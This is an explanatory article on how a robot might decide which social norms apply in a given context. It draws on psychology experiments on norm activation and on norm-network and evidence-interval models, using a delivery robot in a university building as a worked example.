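# How a Robot Decides Which Social Norms Apply: Norm Networks Tied to Context

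## What it means for a norm to apply, and what a robot has to decide

Social norms are informal rules that the members of a group share and hold one another to. Many apply only in certain places, at certain times or to people in certain roles. Most adults switch between the norms of a boardroom and those of a café without noticing. Robots that carry parcels or guide visitors among people need to make the same kind of switch. Researchers in robotics and cognitive science have proposed that such a robot should store its norms together with the situations they belong to, and retrieve only those that fit what it currently perceives.

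*Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) gives an example of a person doing this. A cell phone rings in a library. Its owner whispers "hold on" and walks outside to take the call. The owner's behavior fits several norms that apply at once: one should answer when somebody calls, one must not talk on the phone in a library, and one may whisper there briefly. Outside, the ban on phone talk no longer applies, so the owner speaks in a normal voice.

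### Norms, contexts and cues

Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, define a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough members of a community both follow the instruction and demand that others in the community follow it. This demand separates a norm from a habit. Queueing for coffee is a norm because customers expect it of each other, whereas Malle and colleagues count putting milk in coffee as a widespread preference because nobody expects it of the next customer. The definition does not require punishment, so a norm that nobody has ever had to enforce still counts. Values such as fairness or dignity are not norms under this definition, because they apply to far more actions and contexts than a single instruction does.

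In *Networks of Social and Moral Norms in Human and Robot Agents*, Malle, Scheutz and Austerweil (2017) say that the share of a community that must follow and expect a norm is typically a majority, but varies with the type of norm and the community. They add that a person can follow an illusory norm, one that the community does not in fact follow or expect. A robot can do the same, for instance if its designer gives it a rule that the building's users dropped years ago.

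A context is the combination of place, time, activity, people present and roles on which a norm depends. Robotics has no settled use of the word. In *The Social Context of Human-Robot Interactions*, Thompson, Candon and Vázquez (2025) reviewed 58 papers that rely on the term "social context" and found an explicit definition in only four. Two of those four define it purely by geometry, either as the positions and velocities of nearby agents or as the angle at which two agents approach each other. That may be enough for a robot that has to get down a corridor without bumping into anyone, but a library and a café can have the same geometry and opposite norms about talking.

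The robot perceives a context only through cues, which are features that count as evidence for a context or for a norm. Bookshelves suggest a library, and in any room a ringing phone is evidence for the norm about answering calls.

Norms also differ in type. A prescription is something one should do, a prohibition is something one must not do, and a permission is something one may do. The ringing phone brings up one of each. Sarathy and colleagues write all of them in a single format:

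$$C_1, \dots, C_n \Rightarrow D(A)$$

The $C$s are the conditions that make up the context, $A$ is an action (or a state, such as being quiet), and $D$ is one of three operators: obligatory, forbidden or permissible. A typical norm is "if X is in the library, then yelling is forbidden for X." The operator changes what a planner does with the norm. In Malle and colleagues' account, a prescription gives the robot a goal, a prohibition stops it from pursuing a goal when the means or consequences are forbidden, and a permission only confirms a goal the robot already has.

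### A delivery robot in a university building

Take a robot that works on one floor of a university building. The floor has a library, a boardroom whose door opens off the library, and a café. On some runs the robot is a courier and carries parcels, documents and coffee. On others it is a guide and leads visitors around. (The setting is not far-fetched: one of the papers in Thompson and colleagues' survey describes a robot that explored study, dining and lobby areas in a campus library and student center.)

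In the café the robot should join the queue and call out a customer's name when it arrives with an order. In the library it should keep its volume down. During a meeting in the boardroom it should wait for a pause before it speaks, and it must not roll between the speaker and the screen. The norms also depend on the robot's role. A guide should tell visitors what they are looking at, which is awkward among people who are reading, while a courier in the same spot has no reason to speak. The boardroom also has a wall of books, so the robot can't identify the library by its books alone.

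### Applicable norms and active norms

A norm is applicable when its conditions hold in the situation, whether or not the robot has noticed. It is active when the robot is using it to choose its actions, whether or not it applies. If the courier enters the boardroom, detects the books and treats the room as part of the library, the norm about waiting for a pause is applicable but inactive. A norm can also be active when it isn't applicable, for example when the robot keeps using it after the situation that called for it has ended.

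Olson (2025) gives the example of Google Assistant in *A Formal Theory of Norms*. The software reads out the weather in the morning, but apart from specifically timed alerts, it does not take into account that it should not do so while its user is asleep. That norm applies every night, even though it does not guide the software.

*NormAct* (2026), a benchmark for the planners that choose a robot's actions, builds the same distinction into its tasks. Each task pairs an ordinary stated goal with a norm that applies in the scene but that the instruction leaves out, such as turning off a faucet or staying out of a private room. The planner receives a first-person view of the scene and a prompt that gives no hint about norms in one condition, names a broad category of norm in another, and states the rule in the third. The norm applies equally in all three. If a planner complies only when the prompt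 states the rule, the prompt probably made the norm active. Behavior alone can't confirm this, though, because the planner could also have considered the unstated norm and ranked the goal above it.

That possibility is a reason to separate activation from the later steps, in which the robot may have to weigh active norms against each other and then has to comply. *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) addresses the weighing. In one of its simulations, a vacuum cleaning robot finds broken glass while a person in the other room is on the phone. The robot has four weighted norms: keep the rooms clean (1), do not interrupt someone who is talking (5), avoid damage to yourself (200), and do not let a human come to harm (40,000). It may suspend any norm at any time step, for a penalty proportional to the norm's weight. Ignoring the glass without warning the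 person has an expected penalty above 5,000 for even a single step. Vacuuming it up has a penalty of 200. Interrupting the call to warn the person and leaving the glass has a penalty of about 104, so the robot does that.

The result is sensible, but Kasenberg and Scheutz supply the norms, between one and four depending on the scenario, so their robot never has to decide which ones apply. The delivery robot has to make that decision, and weights do not help with a norm that never became active.

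Compliance can fail separately. Malle and colleagues use the word only for an agent that knows its community follows and demands the norm, and tries to follow it for that reason. A robot that is silent in a library only because its speaker is broken is therefore not complying. An agent can also be given a norm and fail to carry it out. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models that control a simulated household robot, and one part of the test gives them the household's own rules explicitly. The best models still passed only 87 of the 100 episodes in that part. Some of the failures were in choosing the right response and others were in executing it.

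### Why the robot has to select

A robot that checked every action against every norm would not have to select which norms apply, but Malle and colleagues warn that this strategy could quickly lead to "computational explosion". Looking up one action in a list takes little computation, whereas a planner considers sequences of actions. Ten available actions and a plan of six steps make a million possible sequences, and the robot would have to compare each one with its whole store of norms. Malle and colleagues suggest limiting the contexts in which the robot works, and letting it plan mainly from the prescriptions for the current context, which are usually few. If a goal is not among them, the robot can ask.

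Weighing norms makes the growth worse. At every time step, Kasenberg and Scheutz's planner chooses whether to keep or suspend each norm. Four norms give 16 combinations of choices, and twenty give more than a million. The number of states it plans over also grows exponentially. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that the method becomes intractable for even moderately sized sets of norms, and they propose future work on heuristics that pick out the norms likely to be relevant.

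Faster computers would not remove the difficulty, because every stored norm also has conditions that the robot must test. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* points out that even a robot programmed with all its norms from the start still has to identify when C holds in order to follow the rule "if C then A". Selection was supposed to avoid testing every condition of every norm. Having to do so is a small instance of what philosophers call the frame problem, which is how an agent works out what is relevant without examining everything it knows.

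The other shortcut, a single list for all places with no conditions to test, fits the human data fairly poorly. Sarathy and colleagues asked people what one may do in eight everyday scenes and took the seven most frequent answers for each. Of those 56 actions, only 5 appeared in more than one scene. This somewhat understates the overlap, since people do not mention everything they would allow. When other participants judged actions borrowed from the lists for other scenes, they accepted about two thirds of them. For the library, though, they accepted only 43%, so a robot that applied permissions from other scenes there would be wrong more often than right.

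Applying the strictest rule everywhere, so that the robot is quiet and slow in all three rooms, would satisfy some prohibitions, though with drawbacks. It would not help the robot follow prescriptions, which require it to do something. A robot that is silent everywhere never calls out the customer's name in the café and is useless as a guide. Prescriptions also seem to be especially local. In early work that Malle and colleagues report, 95% of the prescriptions that people named for everyday scenes belonged to only one scene.

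Even a list of norms that suited one building perfectly would not work everywhere. Psychologists measure everyday norms as pairs of a behavior and a situation. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies* gives the example of "crying in the library", from a 2011 study by Michele Gelfand and colleagues that covered 180 such pairs in 33 societies. In *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. They found that norms differed between societies and had become more permissive overall over twenty years, though people had become less tolerant of the most vulgar and inconsiderate behavior.

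The relevant community can be as small as a family. Kim and colleagues reversed rules from a simulated family's Korean Lunar New Year so that, for example, the robot had to serve children before elders. Models passed under the reversed rule in 56 of the 57 cases where they had passed under the original. So current models can follow a stated local rule that goes against the usual expectation, at least in this one simulated household, but most of the rules in a university building are unstated.

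### The decisions in order

The delivery robot, or its designer on its behalf, therefore faces a sequence of decisions.

1. **What to store.** A norm network is a store that links norms to contexts and cues, and to other norms that tend to apply along with them. Somebody has to choose how finely to cut the contexts. "Library" may be enough for the courier, while the guide probably needs "library, with visitors, during a tour".

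2. **What to perceive.** The robot cannot attend to everything in a room, so it needs to look for the cues that tell its contexts apart. Bookshelves are a poor choice in this building. A long table with people facing a screen would do better.

3. **What to retrieve.** Given the cues and its current role, the robot has to get from several hundred stored norms, say, to the handful that should guide the next few actions. Weighing and complying begin only after this.

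4. **What to do when unsure.** The boardroom door is half open, two people are talking inside, and the calendar shows no meeting. The robot could act on its best guess, take the more cautious norm, look again, or ask, and asking may itself break the norm in question.

5. **When to let a norm lapse.** A courier that leaves the library for the café should turn its volume back up, and the doorway is a convenient sign that the time has come. Other changes have no doorway. The meeting in the boardroom breaks up while the robot is still inside, people stand and start chatting, and the norm about waiting for a pause lapses, although the robot has not moved and the table, the screen and the books are all where they were.

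## How situations bring norms to mind in people

Most people decide which norms apply without effort, so a designer might hope to copy how they do it. Psychologists have several theories about how a situation brings a norm to mind. These theories would lead to different robots, but the evidence for each is patchy.

### Three theories

Focus theory comes from Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*. On this theory a norm is not in force all the time, even in someone who accepts it. It guides behavior mainly while something draws the person's attention to it. Cialdini and colleagues also separate two meanings of the word "norm". A descriptive norm is what most people do, and an injunctive norm is what most people approve or disapprove of. The two conflict in a parking garage covered in litter, where the floor suggests that people litter although most people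 disapprove of it. Which of the two a driver follows should then depend on which one has the driver's attention. (In Malle and colleagues' sense of the word, littering in that garage is not a norm at all, since nobody demands it.)

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), explains how situations bring norms to mind through scripts, which are stored knowledge of how a familiar kind of situation usually unfolds and who does what in it. A person first categorizes the situation, for instance as a restaurant meal, and the category brings to mind its script and the norms that belong to it.

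In 1981 the psychologists Harvey and Enzle proposed that memory stores norms as a network, to explain why people who have just done something wrong become more willing to help. Cialdini and colleagues reasoned that if norms are linked, attention to one should also activate others that are close to it in meaning, and the closest ones most strongly. This process is called spreading activation, because activation passes along the links between items in memory.

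If somebody hangs a sign about recycling in the café, the script theory says little changes, because the place is still a café. In a network, the sign would make neighboring norms more active, such as the one against dropping napkins on the floor. The two theories also predict different mistakes. On the script theory, a person who mistakes the boardroom for a library would get all the library's norms at once and none of the boardroom's. In a network, the long table and the screen could still partly activate the norm about waiting for a pause.

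Focus theory is about when a norm that people already hold affects what they do. It does not specify how a place brings its norms to mind, so it is compatible with either of the other accounts.

### Litter as a cue

Cialdini and colleagues tested focus theory with littering, which is easy to observe and widely disapproved of. In their first experiment, 139 people returned to their cars in a hospital parking garage, where the researchers had either cleaned the floor or covered it with litter. On the way, each person met a stranger who worked for the researchers and, in half of the cases, dropped a handbill in plain view. At the car, each person found a large handbill under the windshield wiper. There were no bins, so they had to take it with them or drop it.

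When the stranger only walked past, 14% of people littered in the clean garage and 32% in the littered one. When the stranger dropped a handbill, the figures were 6% and 54%. The gap between the garages grew from 18 to 48 percentage points, a statistically significant increase. This fits the idea that the falling paper drew attention to the floor and to what people usually do there. Imitation alone would have raised littering in both garages, so the fall from 14% to 6% in the clean garage counts against it, but that fall was not statistically significant by itself.

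Two further experiments tested whether a single piece of litter would produce the same fall in littering with no litterer in sight. On a path in an amusement park, 18% of visitors dropped a handbill when the path was clean and 10% when one handbill already lay on it, again without a significant difference. On the most littered paths, about 40% did. In a dormitory mailroom, the researchers used litter that was harder to overlook, a hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind. Among the 484 residents observed, 10.7% littered when the floor was clean, 3.6% when only the rind was there, and 26.7% when the rind lay among a lot of other litter. The difference between the clean floor and the rind alone was significant.

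The fourth experiment began by accident on a windy day, when litter in the garage blew into a line against a wall, as if somebody had swept it there, and almost nobody littered after the stranger dropped a handbill. Cialdini and colleagues then swept the litter into three piles. When the stranger dropped a handbill, 45% of people littered if the rest lay scattered and 18% if it lay in piles. When the stranger only walked past, the piles made little difference (33% and 29%). The sign of disapproval was in how the litter was arranged, so a robot whose vision system returned only a list of objects would have the same cues in both cases.

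The fifth experiment tested the network idea. One group of students rated how strongly various behaviors count as norms, and another rated how closely each is related to not littering. The researchers used the ratings to choose three norms about as strong as the one against littering but progressively less related to it: recycling, turning off lights and voting. They put handbills on 259 windshields outside a public library. Drivers littered 10% of the handbills that asked them not to litter, 15% of those about recycling, 18% of those about lights, 22% of those about voting, and 25% of those that recommended visiting an art museum.

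The overall trend was significant and is what a network would produce, but the only significant difference between individual messages was the one between 10% and 25%. There is also a simpler explanation for part of the trend. A driver who has just read "please recycle" has a direct reason to keep the handbill, since it can be recycled, whether or not norms are linked in memory.

Cialdini and colleagues concede that nobody could check what the people in these experiments were attending to. They also concede that a lone piece of litter may have reminded people of society's disapproval rather than of how clean everyone else had kept the place. Later work supports the broader claim. In a second paper with the same main title, *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini (2000) report three experiments with 552 adults, who followed the norm against littering only when the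 experiment had focused them on it.

*The Transsituational Influence of Social Norms* (Reno, Cialdini and Kallgren, 1993) reports that drawing attention to what people approve of reduced littering even after participants had moved to a different place. Drawing attention to what people do had much less effect after the move. So in people, too, a norm can stay active after they leave the place that activated it. This is harmless for littering, since the norm against it holds nearly everywhere, but it can cause mistakes with norms about volume, which vary from place to place.

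The rind result is less secure than the others. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter from a group that promotes reproducible research, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues. The state of the surroundings again influenced whether people littered, but even a single piece of litter could lead people to litter, the opposite of the rind's effect. A designer can therefore rely on the finding that visible traces of other people's behavior change what people do, but it would be rash to assume that one conspicuous violation strengthens a norm.

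### Pictures of libraries

In *The Silence of the Library*, Aarts and Dijksterhuis (2003) tested whether seeing a setting automatically activates its norms. Fifty students looked at a picture for 30 seconds. One group saw the inside of a library and expected to visit it afterwards. A second group saw the same picture but didn't expect to go there, and a third saw an empty railway platform and expected to visit that. All of them then decided as quickly as they could whether strings of letters were real words.

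Students who expected to visit the library recognized words such as "quiet" and "whisper" in 524 milliseconds on average. Those who had only looked at the picture of the library took 568, and those who had seen the platform took 578. The groups did not differ reliably on words unrelated to silence. The library picture had a measurable effect only when students also expected to go there.

In a second experiment, 69 students read ten words aloud into a microphone after the same preparation. Those who expected to visit the library spoke at 83.2 decibels, compared with 84.6 for those who had only looked at it and 84.5 for the platform group. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the difference between men and women, which was about 3 decibels.

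The third experiment was about table manners. Students who expected to visit an exclusive restaurant cleared away the crumbs of a biscuit 1.79 times on average, compared with 0.60 times for students who expected to visit a railway station. A month earlier, Aarts and Dijksterhuis had measured how quickly each student connected that restaurant with good manners. The quicker ones later cleared away more crumbs (a correlation of .65), but only if they had seen the restaurant. How often students had recently been to such a restaurant made no difference. Aarts and Dijksterhuis conclude that people can learn links between places and norms from others, without much practice of their own. *Automatic Normative Behavior in Environments* (Aarts, Dijksterhuis and Custers, 2003) reports two follow-up experiments on whether the effect depends on how strongly a person tends to conform.

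Aarts and Dijksterhuis point out that somebody who passes a library on the way to the cafeteria has little reason to lower their voice. A courier robot that sees bookshelves through an open door on its way to the café is in a similar position. If people's goals do affect which norms come to mind, it would be useful for the robot to consider its destination as well as what it perceives when deciding which norms to activate.

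There are good reasons to doubt the effect, however. Aarts and Dijksterhuis built on earlier research on behavioral priming, in which a reminder of a group changes how people act. For example, people who have been thinking about the elderly move more slowly. Other researchers later failed to reproduce several of the best-known results of this kind, and many psychologists became skeptical of the whole field. The library experiments also had only about 20 students per group, and most of the main tests passed the usual 5% threshold narrowly. The failed replications cast less doubt on the word-recognition result, because it concerns what comes to mind rather than what people then do, but that result rests on about 17 students per group. A designer could still use the goal effect as a reason to try including the robot's destination among its cues, and then test whether that helps.

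*Silence and Table Manners* (Joly, Stapel and Lindenberg, 2008) reports two studies in which a setting made its norms more relevant if participants expected to go there, and also if it contained people or traces of people, such as a glass of wine on a table. These results should carry no weight in a design, because co-author Diederik Stapel fabricated data on a large scale. Willem Levelt, who chaired the investigation, counted 55 fraudulent papers among Stapel's 137 publications and found serious evidence of fraud in ten more. The earliest confirmed case dates from 2004, according to *Levelt* (2012), an article in Tilburg University's newspaper, Univers. This does not show that the 2008 paper is fraudulent, and researchers could still easily test with honest data whether a half-empty glass makes a norm more active.

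### Asking people for the norms of a scene

The priming experiments measure active norms indirectly, through word recognition or voice level. In *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations*, Malle, Austerweil and colleagues (2021) asked people directly for the norms, using photographs of eight public scenes: a library, a boardroom, a restaurant, a public restroom, a jogging path, a beach, a cave and a vegetable harvest.

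In the generation task, 119 participants each saw four of the scenes. A short sentence first gave them a role, such as farm worker. They then had up to 60 seconds to type answers to one question, which was the same for all four scenes. Some participants were asked what they were supposed to do there, others what they were allowed to do, and others what they were not allowed to do. Two coders grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "be quiet" and "don't talk".

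People produced an average of 6.4 prescriptions and 5.0 prohibitions per scene, and they agreed with each other more about the prescriptions. Malle and colleagues then took the ten most frequent answers for each scene and counted how many were unique, meaning they appeared in no other scene's top ten. Of the 80 prescriptions, 87.5% were unique, compared with 82.5% of permissions and only 48.8% of the 80 prohibitions. *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (Malle, Rosen and colleagues, 2020), which apparently draws on the same answers, reports slightly fewer unique prohibitions (46%). On average, each prohibition turned up in about one other scene, compared with about one other scene for every eight prescriptions.

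Malle and colleagues ran a second version of the generation task, with 120 people per norm type, that addresses two objections. The differences remained when the question asked what was "forbidden" instead of "not allowed", which suggests that people didn't produce fewer prohibitions merely because a negation takes longer to process. People also don't seem to have been just listing whatever the picture made them think of, since other participants who did that gave very different answers. For the restaurant, only one of the ten most frequent prescriptions resembled any of the ten most frequent associations.

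Asking people to list norms underestimates how much they agree. Sarathy and colleagues found that only 32% of participants listed "using computers" as something one may do in a library. When they asked other people whether each of the seven most frequent answers for the library was allowed, 99% of the responses were "yes". A designer who collects norms this way should not discard an item just because few people mentioned it.

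### Recognizing norms, and what d′ measures

The second task measured recognition. Participants saw a scene and then 14 actions, one after another, and pressed a key to answer a question such as "Are you supposed to do this here?" Seven of the actions were frequent answers for that scene in the generation task, and the rest were frequent answers for other scenes. After excluding people with unusable data, Malle and colleagues had 322 participants, each of whom judged only one type of norm.

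| Norm type | "Yes" to actions from the scene shown | "Yes" to actions from other scenes | Time to say "yes", scene shown | Time to say "yes", other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription | 95% | 51% | 1087 ms | 1330 ms |
| Permission | 98% | 65% | 1095 ms | 1318 ms |
| Prohibition | 83% | 68% | 1522 ms | 1374 ms |

The percentages of "yes" mix two things. One is how well people can tell the two sets of actions apart, and the other is how ready they are to say "yes" to anything. Signal detection theory separates them with a measure called d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

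$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the proportion of "yes" answers to actions from the scene shown, and $F$ is the proportion for actions from other scenes. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, in standard deviations from the mean. Someone who says "yes" at the same rate to both sets of actions has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

The percentages in the table give a d′ of about 1.6 for prescriptions (1.64 − 0.03) and about 0.5 for prohibitions (0.95 − 0.47). Malle and colleagues report 1.44 and 0.50, which are averages of individual scores and so need not equal the scores calculated from average percentages. Under the usual assumptions, a person with a d′ of 1.44 who saw one action from each set would pick the one that belongs to the scene about 85% of the time. A person with a d′ of 0.50 would pick it about 64% of the time, compared with 50%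 for guessing.

The measure, d′, counts a "yes" to an action from another scene as an error, but that answer is often correct. For example, a rule against littering listed for the beach would also hold in the boardroom. Prohibitions overlap more between scenes, so their d′ would be lower even among people who knew exactly which rules hold where. Malle and colleagues reject this explanation because participants were also less inclined in general to say "yes" to prohibitions, but overlap lowers d′ however inclined people are to say "yes". Better evidence for their view is that participants confirmed only 83% of the prohibitions from the scene they were viewing. Overlap cannot explain that result, although weaker agreement about what is forbidden in the scene might.

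### Why prescriptions and prohibitions might work differently

Malle and colleagues infer that seeing a scene directly activates its prescriptions, while people look up a prohibition only when they consider the action it forbids. Prescriptions would then already be active when the question appears, which would explain why people confirmed them about a quarter of a second faster than prescriptions from other scenes. People were slower to confirm prohibitions when they came from the scene shown. Malle and colleagues cannot explain this reversal and suspect it is a fluke, because an ongoing replication with new scenes finds equal times. People also took longer to reject prohibitions than prescriptions (1779 ms against 1443 ms), which fits the inference that they have to look prohibitions up.

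A functional argument supports this division. Someone who enters a room needs only one prescription to get started, but the number of things they must not do there has no limit, and most of them would never occur to anybody. In an example from Malle and colleagues, a beach that forbids nudity needs an explicit norm because some beaches allow it, but no beach needs a norm against murder. The data went against the opposite prediction they also considered, that prohibitions would be more closely tied to scenes because people tend to give negative things more weight.

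The inference suggests two retrieval processes for the delivery robot. On entering the library, the robot would activate the library's prescriptions, but it would look up prohibitions only for the actions its planner proposes. That lookup works only if the planner describes the action in the right terms. If the planner proposes "drive to the far end of the table", the robot will not retrieve the rule against passing between the speaker and the screen unless it first works out that the route passes between them.

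People may not run this check reliably. In Cialdini and colleagues' study outside a library, every driver had to do something with a handbill, and a quarter of those whose handbill recommended the art museum dropped it. Either these drivers never evaluated dropping it as an action, or they did but the prohibition did not come to mind, or it came to mind and they littered anyway. The robot does not need to copy this, since a program can run the check before every action.

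Associations between places and typical activities could also explain the speed advantage. Many of the things people are supposed to do in a place are things they typically do there, such as reading in a library. A picture of a library could therefore make "reading" easier to recognize without activating any norm. This would fit the finding that permissions showed nearly the same advantage as prescriptions. The comparison with free associations counts against this explanation for the generation task, but Malle and colleagues report no such comparison for response times.

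Both tasks also use direct questions about norms. In the terms of focus theory, every participant's full attention was on norms from the first question. The results therefore reveal much about which norms people connect with a scene, but provide little evidence about whether the scene would activate those norms in someone who had come in to look for a friend.

The choice of scenes also limits the conclusions. The eight scenes include places as different as a cave and a boardroom. Eight kinds of eating place would probably have produced fewer unique prescriptions, though Malle and colleagues note that even formal and informal restaurants have different norms. The delivery robot's library and boardroom are both among the eight scenes, but a real building also has reading rooms, seminar rooms and lounges that resemble each other. Malle and colleagues add that people may think of more prohibitions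 in dangerous places, and agree more about them, so a robot in a chemistry laboratory should probably have its prohibitions active before it plans anything.

All the participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and 82% of those in the first generation study were White, so the norms they listed may not suit a given building. The ways scenes activate norms might vary less between populations than the norms themselves, but these data cannot show whether they do. The papers are also not fully independent evidence. The recognition experiments of 2017 and 2021 are probably the same experiment, because they used the same pictures and questions, recruited 360 people each and gave nearly identical results for permissions.

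None of this shows that norms form a network in memory. Malle and colleagues' only evidence of structure is that people tend to list the most widely shared norms first, and the correlation is weak (−.26). Norms that come to mind together might be linked to each other, or the same features of the scene might activate each one separately. Links based on meaning alone would also be a poor guide to norms. "Table" and "chair" are closely connected in memory, as Malle and colleagues point out, but people are supposed to eat at tables and sit on chairs.

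## Recording which norms belong to which settings, roles and activities

Nobody knows how human memory organizes norms, so a designer building a norm store for a robot has no finished model to copy. The natural first step is to decide what each entry contains, because everything the robot retrieves depends on it.

### What one entry contains

In the rule format of Sarathy and colleagues, an entry has conditions, a norm type and an action, as in "if X is in the library, then talking is forbidden for X." People disagree about that rule, though, and the robot may have evidence from only a few of them. The full format therefore puts an interval in front of each norm:

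$$[\alpha, \beta] :: C_1, \dots, C_n \Rightarrow D(A)$$

The interval comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that can represent ignorance. Each piece of evidence has a weight, called its mass, and the masses add up to 1. Some of the mass supports the norm, some counts against it, and the rest, which does neither, is uncommitted. The lower number, α, is the belief in the norm, which is the mass that supports it. The upper number, β, is the norm's plausibility, which is 1 minus the mass that counts against it. The gap between them is the uncommitted mass.

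Sarathy and colleagues illustrate this with five norms for a library. The last three columns follow from the intervals.

| Norm in the library | Interval | For | Against | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being quiet is obligatory | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Reading is permissible | [0.8, 0.95] | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Yelling is forbidden | [0.9, 1] | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Talking is obligatory | [0, 0.3] | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
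| Talking is forbidden | [0.3, 0.6] | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The interval for "talking is forbidden" could come from ten equally reliable sources, of which three indicate a ban, four indicate that there is none, and three are unclear. A single probability of 0.45 would hide this, because it could also describe a robot that had asked hardly anyone. With no evidence, the interval is [0, 1], and the robot should ask somebody. If a hundred people split evenly, the interval is [0.5, 0.5], and the robot would learn little by asking because the community itself disagrees.

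The intervals for "talking is forbidden" and "talking is obligatory" are both 0.3 wide, although Sarathy and colleagues describe the first as wider. All the committed evidence about whether talking is obligatory counts against it, while the evidence about whether talking is forbidden is split between for and against.

Norms with the same conditions and the same type make up a norm frame. "Yelling is forbidden" and "talking is forbidden" belong to one frame for the library, and "reading is permissible" belongs to another. The frame is also the unit in which the robot learns. Sarathy and colleagues tested this with 30 people's yes-or-no judgments about whether six actions were allowed in a library and six on a jogging path. Their algorithm treats one person's answers for a place as a string of six yeses and noes, so it can capture which answers tend to go together. The number of possible strings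 doubles with each added action, from 64 for six actions to 16,384 for fourteen, which is a good reason to keep frames small.

At the start all the mass is uncommitted and every interval is [0, 1]. After each person's answers, the algorithm updates its belief in every norm $N$ in the frame:

$$\text{Bel}_{\text{new}}(N) = p_1 \cdot \text{Bel}_{\text{old}}(N) + p_2 \cdot \text{Bel}(N \mid d)$$

Here $d$ is the new set of answers, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ set the weights of the old and new evidence. Plausibility changes in the same way. By the thirtieth person, the intervals had narrowed around the share of people who had said yes. Four of the actions, including running, appeared in both frames, and the algorithm reached different values for them in the two places.

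The test was easy, since a simple tally would have produced the same shares. Everybody's answers had equal weight, and the algorithm did not have to deal with missing ones. The format also allows for unclear or unreliable sources, and the method should be more useful with those.

An interval also doesn't show how much a violation matters. People could agree completely that one should push in one's chair and shouldn't yell, yet care far more about the yelling. In their paper on teaching norms to robots, Malle and colleagues therefore add three things to the entry: the community the norm belongs to, the share of that community that follows it, and the strength of the demand, on a scale from −1 for the strongest prohibitions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions. The share and the strength are worth keeping separate because, as they note, a strong demand sometimes persists after people have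 begun to ignore it.

One entry for the delivery robot might cover a courier passing between the speaker and the screen in the boardroom during a meeting. In this example, which uses invented values, the action has a strength of −0.7 among the regular users of this floor. About 95% of people avoid it, and the interval for the norm is [0.8, 1].

### From a table to a network

The simplest way to arrange such entries is in a table, which Malle and colleagues picture as a cube with contexts along one side, actions along another and strength of demand along the third. One slice of the cube contains all the norms for one context. Most actions have no entry in a given slice, and the robot treats them as irrelevant in that context. This works well for a robot that is sure of its context, but the cube doesn't record which norms tend to apply together.

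The network that Malle and colleagues proposed in 2019 records which norms tend to apply in the same contexts. Each node represents a norm and how strongly it is demanded, and the link between two nodes is the probability that both become active in the same context. Widely shared or important norms form the core, and weaker ones lie at the edge. Norms for the same context form dense clusters, and a few nodes link the clusters, so the path between any two norms is short. Networks of word meanings have the same overall shape, but Malle and colleagues expect norms to cluster even more tightly.

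Only a little of this is based on data. When people listed norms for a single scene, their answers clustered into networks with a core. The published example is a drawing of the library's prescriptions, in which larger circles stand for norms that more people named. But a drawing of one scene can't show links between scenes, and Malle and colleagues present the core, the clusters and the short paths as hypotheses about the network as a whole.

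If the clusters do have linking nodes, most of them are probably prohibitions. Among the most frequent answers that Malle and colleagues collected for their eight scenes, fifteen different prohibitions appeared in more than one scene, including one that appeared in five. Only five prescriptions appeared in more than one scene, each in two.

A designer also has to decide what a link between two norms should measure. For people, Malle and colleagues use a link to mean that the two norms come to mind together. A robot's store should record how often the norms apply together. These measures can differ because people may never think of a norm that everybody follows.

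### Counting norms on one floor

Suppose the courier has made 20 visits: eight to the library, six to the boardroom during meetings and six to the café. After each visit, a member of staff marked which of six norms had applied. "Keep the doorway clear" applied on all 20 visits, and "keep your volume down" on the 14 library and boardroom visits. "Wait for a pause before speaking" applied on all six boardroom visits, and "don't pass between the speaker and the screen" on the four that had slides. In the café, "join the queue" applied on four visits and "call out the customer's name" on five, and both applied on three of the six visits.

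The obvious link weight is the share of visits on which both norms applied. An alternative is to divide that share by the one to expect if the two norms were unrelated:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{P(i \text{ and } j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

A value of 1 means that the norms apply together as often as chance predicts.

| Pair of norms | Visits with both | Share of visits | Ratio to chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doorway and volume | 14 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
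| Volume and pause | 6 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| Doorway and queue | 4 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Pause and screen | 4 | 0.20 | 3.3 |
| Queue and name | 3 | 0.15 | 3.0 |
| Volume and queue | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When links are weighted by simple share, the strongest one joins the doorway rule to the volume rule, only because both are common. The ratio produces a more useful network, with one strongly linked pair of rules for the boardroom and another for the café, while the volume rule links the boardroom to the library. The doorway rule has a ratio of 1 with every other rule, so it gives no information about where the robot is. The designer can therefore store it just once, for the whole floor.

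The counts can also show that an entry is missing a condition. The screen rule applied on only four of the six visits to the boardroom, which suggests that "boardroom, during a meeting" is too broad and that the entry should mention slides. Malle and colleagues expect a robot to refine its contexts in this way as it works. In their example, a nursing robot starts with "be quiet in a patient's room" and later learns that it should answer if the patient asks a question.

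Twenty visits are far too few for a real store. A zero may only mean that the situation hasn't come up yet, and staff can mark only the norms that are already on the list. The ratios also depend on the robot's schedule, so the designer should keep the counts for each context as well as the links.

### Roles and activities

A robot whose norms were recorded by place alone would soon apply some of them in the wrong role. For example, when Malle and colleagues asked people about a restaurant, they answered in the role of a waitress. If a designer recorded those answers only under "restaurant", a robot that came in as a customer might start taking orders.

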